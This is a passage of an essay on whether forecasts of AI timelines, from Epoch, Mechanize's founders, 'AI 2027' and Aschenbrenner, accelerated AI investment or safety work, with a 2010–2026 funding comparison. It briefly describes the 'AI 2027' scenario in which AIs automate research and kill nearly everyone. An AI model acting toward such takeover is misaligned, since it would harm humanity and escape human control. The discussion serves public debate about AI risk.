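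### The quarrel over Epoch

Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, according to Fortune. Another critic thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on AI capabilities. Epoch publicly congratulated the founders. It had received grants from Open Philanthropy, so some donors who had paid for forecasts because they feared AI now wondered whether they had trained people to speed up its development.

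Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, replied that he had started the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance he favoured faster progress, partly because it might come in time to help his older relatives. He said he would refuse a hundred-year delay even if it cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15 percent to 1 percent, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views. He also pointed out that "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" both relied heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagreed with them.

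Defenders of Mechanize's founders added that Barnett in particular had never hidden his opinions, so donors could have known what they were paying for. One of the company's investors said he feared a data centre full of artificial geniuses much more than AI doing ordinary jobs. The objection is that skills such as carrying out long plans and correcting mistakes are useful in AI research as well as in accounting, so a company that sells training for AI in office work is also improving the systems that could automate AI laboratories.

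Mechanize's effect, good or bad, depends on whether other companies would have sold the same thing, and several soon did. In March 2026 Deeptune raised $43 million for its "training gyms", which simulate the work of accountants and customer support staff (Fortune, 2026). *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another competitor, whose backers include DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Mechanize itself raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, according to *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* from the company-tracking site Distill Intelligence. It had 30 to 50 employees. AI companies wanted these environments badly enough that they would probably have had them within months even without Mechanize.

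### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo is the opposite case. He worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it. His refusal is some of the best evidence in this history that a forecast affected someone's behaviour, because a person who expected AGI in 2080 would have had little reason to risk so much money.

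Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027" in April 2025. One of his co-authors was Scott Alexander, who had argued against OpenAI's openness ten years earlier. In their scenario, an American company automates its own AI research, China steals the model, and the two countries race to superintelligence. "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the AIs kill nearly everyone, and in the other, the developers stop at the last minute and make the AIs safe. Kokotajlo called even the second ending "a terrifying path" and did not recommend trying it.

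He told Rodriguez in a September 2025 podcast interview that part of the motive was to "wake up the world". The heads of the AI companies were saying publicly that they would build superhuman systems within a few years, and many of their employees believed it, but most other people had no idea. The authors wanted to alert governments and the public, not to recruit builders.

Rodriguez reports that more than a million people read the scenario, which is about the dangers of an AI race, in its first few weeks. One of them was JD Vance, the US vice-president. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that May, Vance said he didn't know whether the country should pause if AI became dangerous, since China might not pause too.

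But Vance did not need "AI 2027" to learn about the rivalry with China. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a presidential order of January 2025 had already made American dominance in AI official policy. Companies and investors also show little sign of having changed their plans because of "AI 2027". Kokotajlo says the scenario seemed less wild to people at the laboratories than to everyone else.

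### Three dates in nineteen months

When Kokotajlo published the scenario, his median date for superintelligence was 2027, according to Rodriguez. By September 2025 he had moved it to 2029, based on an improved forecasting model and two new results from the independent evaluator METR. One study found that AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down while the programmers believed they were working faster, which suggested that enthusiastic reports from the laboratories were unreliable. The other found that AI systems could complete coding tasks that took people about an hour, and that this length was doubling roughly every six months.

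Kurzweil's formula also works for this trend. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour to one-month tasks takes log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. At six months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in 3.7 years, in the spring of 2029; at four months, it would do so in early 2028. Raising the threshold to two-month tasks would add one doubling, or six months at the slower rate. Kokotajlo thought that AI able to do month-long tasks would probably be automating AI research, after which progress could speed up dramatically.

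On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Every forecaster in the update now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless the world deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one of the laboratories.

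Revisions like these reflect well on the forecasters and offer a rough test of their influence. If laboratories and investors were following the AI Futures Project's dates, the move to 2029 should have made them less hurried. Yet Anthropic raised $30 billion five months after Kokotajlo described the change.

### Leaving, staying and asking for limits

Members of OpenAI's superalignment team acted on much the same beliefs in different ways. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and the team dissolved. Leike continued his safety work at Anthropic, a competitor. In June, Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence, another laboratory that was supposed to be safer than earlier ones. It raised $1 billion that September without a product. Aschenbrenner, who also published his essay in June, went into investing.

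Other forecasters have stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to a BBC report quoted in *Jacob Coxon Archives* on Erkan's Field Diary. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Both men took the danger seriously, so they must have disagreed mainly about whether someone inside the company could reduce it. The blogger who quoted Hubinger dismissed such statements as hype. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his job, although frightening forecasts can make a product sound powerful.

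Avital Balwit, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at Bankman-Fried's charity and later married him, wrote in June 2024 that the next five years might be the last she would work. She was then working at Anthropic, a company that might bring about the end of work she expected, and is now chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Short timelines have had a clearer influence on what campaigners ask for. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to disclose what their systems can do. He accepts that disclosing this six months late is harmless while progress is fairly slow, but says it would be unacceptable once a company had automated its research, because the public might find out after everything important had happened. He also wants funding for technology that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance with a treaty. Inspectors would first track most of the world's advanced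 chips, so that any hidden data centre would be small by comparison. Devices attached to the chips could then let companies run existing models but not train new ones. The technology would take years to develop, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 has to start campaigning well before most people see the need.

No one knows how many people have taken up safety or policy work because of these forecasts, since the evidence is again mostly individual stories.

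### 2010 and 2026

| | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups trying to build AGI | A handful of small ones, including DeepMind, Vicarious and OpenCog | Most of the largest technology companies and many start-ups; the last full survey, in 2020, found 72 projects |
| Money | £2 million for DeepMind's first round | $30 billion for Anthropic in one round |
| Belief in short timelines | Rare even among enthusiasts, whose median date for passing a Turing test was 2040 | Common in the leading laboratories and familiar to senior politicians |
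| What one more forecast could add | An introduction to one of very few willing investors | A small share of an enormous total, unless it changes what a government does |

The numbers of projects are hard to compare, because nobody counted them in 2010 and the surveys of 2017 and 2020 included academic groups with very little money. Funding has clearly grown. Fortune reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The New Claw Times reports that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 for a new laboratory in London. That is about 340 times what DeepMind raised in its first round, when it was at the same stage, in the same city and pursuing the same method.

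Jaan Tallinn estimates that the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on AI. If another forecast persuaded investors to add $1 billion that they would otherwise have spent on something else, the extra money would cover about nine hours of spending at that rate. Even $45 billion, the highest figure for Aschenbrenner's fund, would cover only 16 days, and most of the fund's money never reached an AI laboratory. The speed-up calculation for DeepMind depended most on the chance that no one else would have paid, which is close to zero for a leading laboratory in 2026.

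Safety work is still small enough for a forecast to make a difference. Tallinn estimates that it receives less than $1 billion a year. A forecast that moved $100 million into safety work would increase that total by at least a tenth, while the same amount would fund less than an hour of capability work. A forecaster today who persuades as many donors as investors therefore probably does proportionally far more for safety, even if some of the safety research ends up helping capability work. This was not the case in 2010, when both fields were tiny.

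### Who still needs persuading

The best argument that the precedent carries over is that a government in 2024 was in much the same position as Thiel in 2010, with great resources and little competition from others who took AGI seriously. When Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, read Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", he thought a general or a national security official would read it and decide to act. He also worries that people who want to accelerate no matter what will use the essay, regardless of what Aschenbrenner believes. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, but that doesn't prove the commissioners got the idea there. Either way, a government programme would be much larger than any private investor's contribution,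 and it could give other governments a reason to start their own.

A trusted forecaster can also steady investors when share prices fall. In January 2025 shares in AI companies fell when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Aschenbrenner's fund bought. Goldman reports that a major technology fund held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." Fortune (2025) wrote that belief in AGI and its timing had become "one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy".

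However, investors can now look at AI companies' sales without having any opinion about the singularity. Legg had to look for job applicants who didn't find his forecast ridiculous, while today's applicants have often heard similar dates from the head of the company. Forecasters also increasingly get their evidence from what the laboratories are doing. "AI 2027" described a race that was already under way, and its dates were revised in 2026 because of progress at a laboratory. The companies now seem to influence the forecasts more than the forecasts influence them, which is the reverse of 2010.

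This second argument is much stronger for private investment. DeepMind's early backers had almost nothing to go on except a forecast and their opinion of the founders, but investors in 2026 react to sales, debts and the cost of data centres. In November, when the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates about two years earlier, SharonAI's shares fell another 11 percent.
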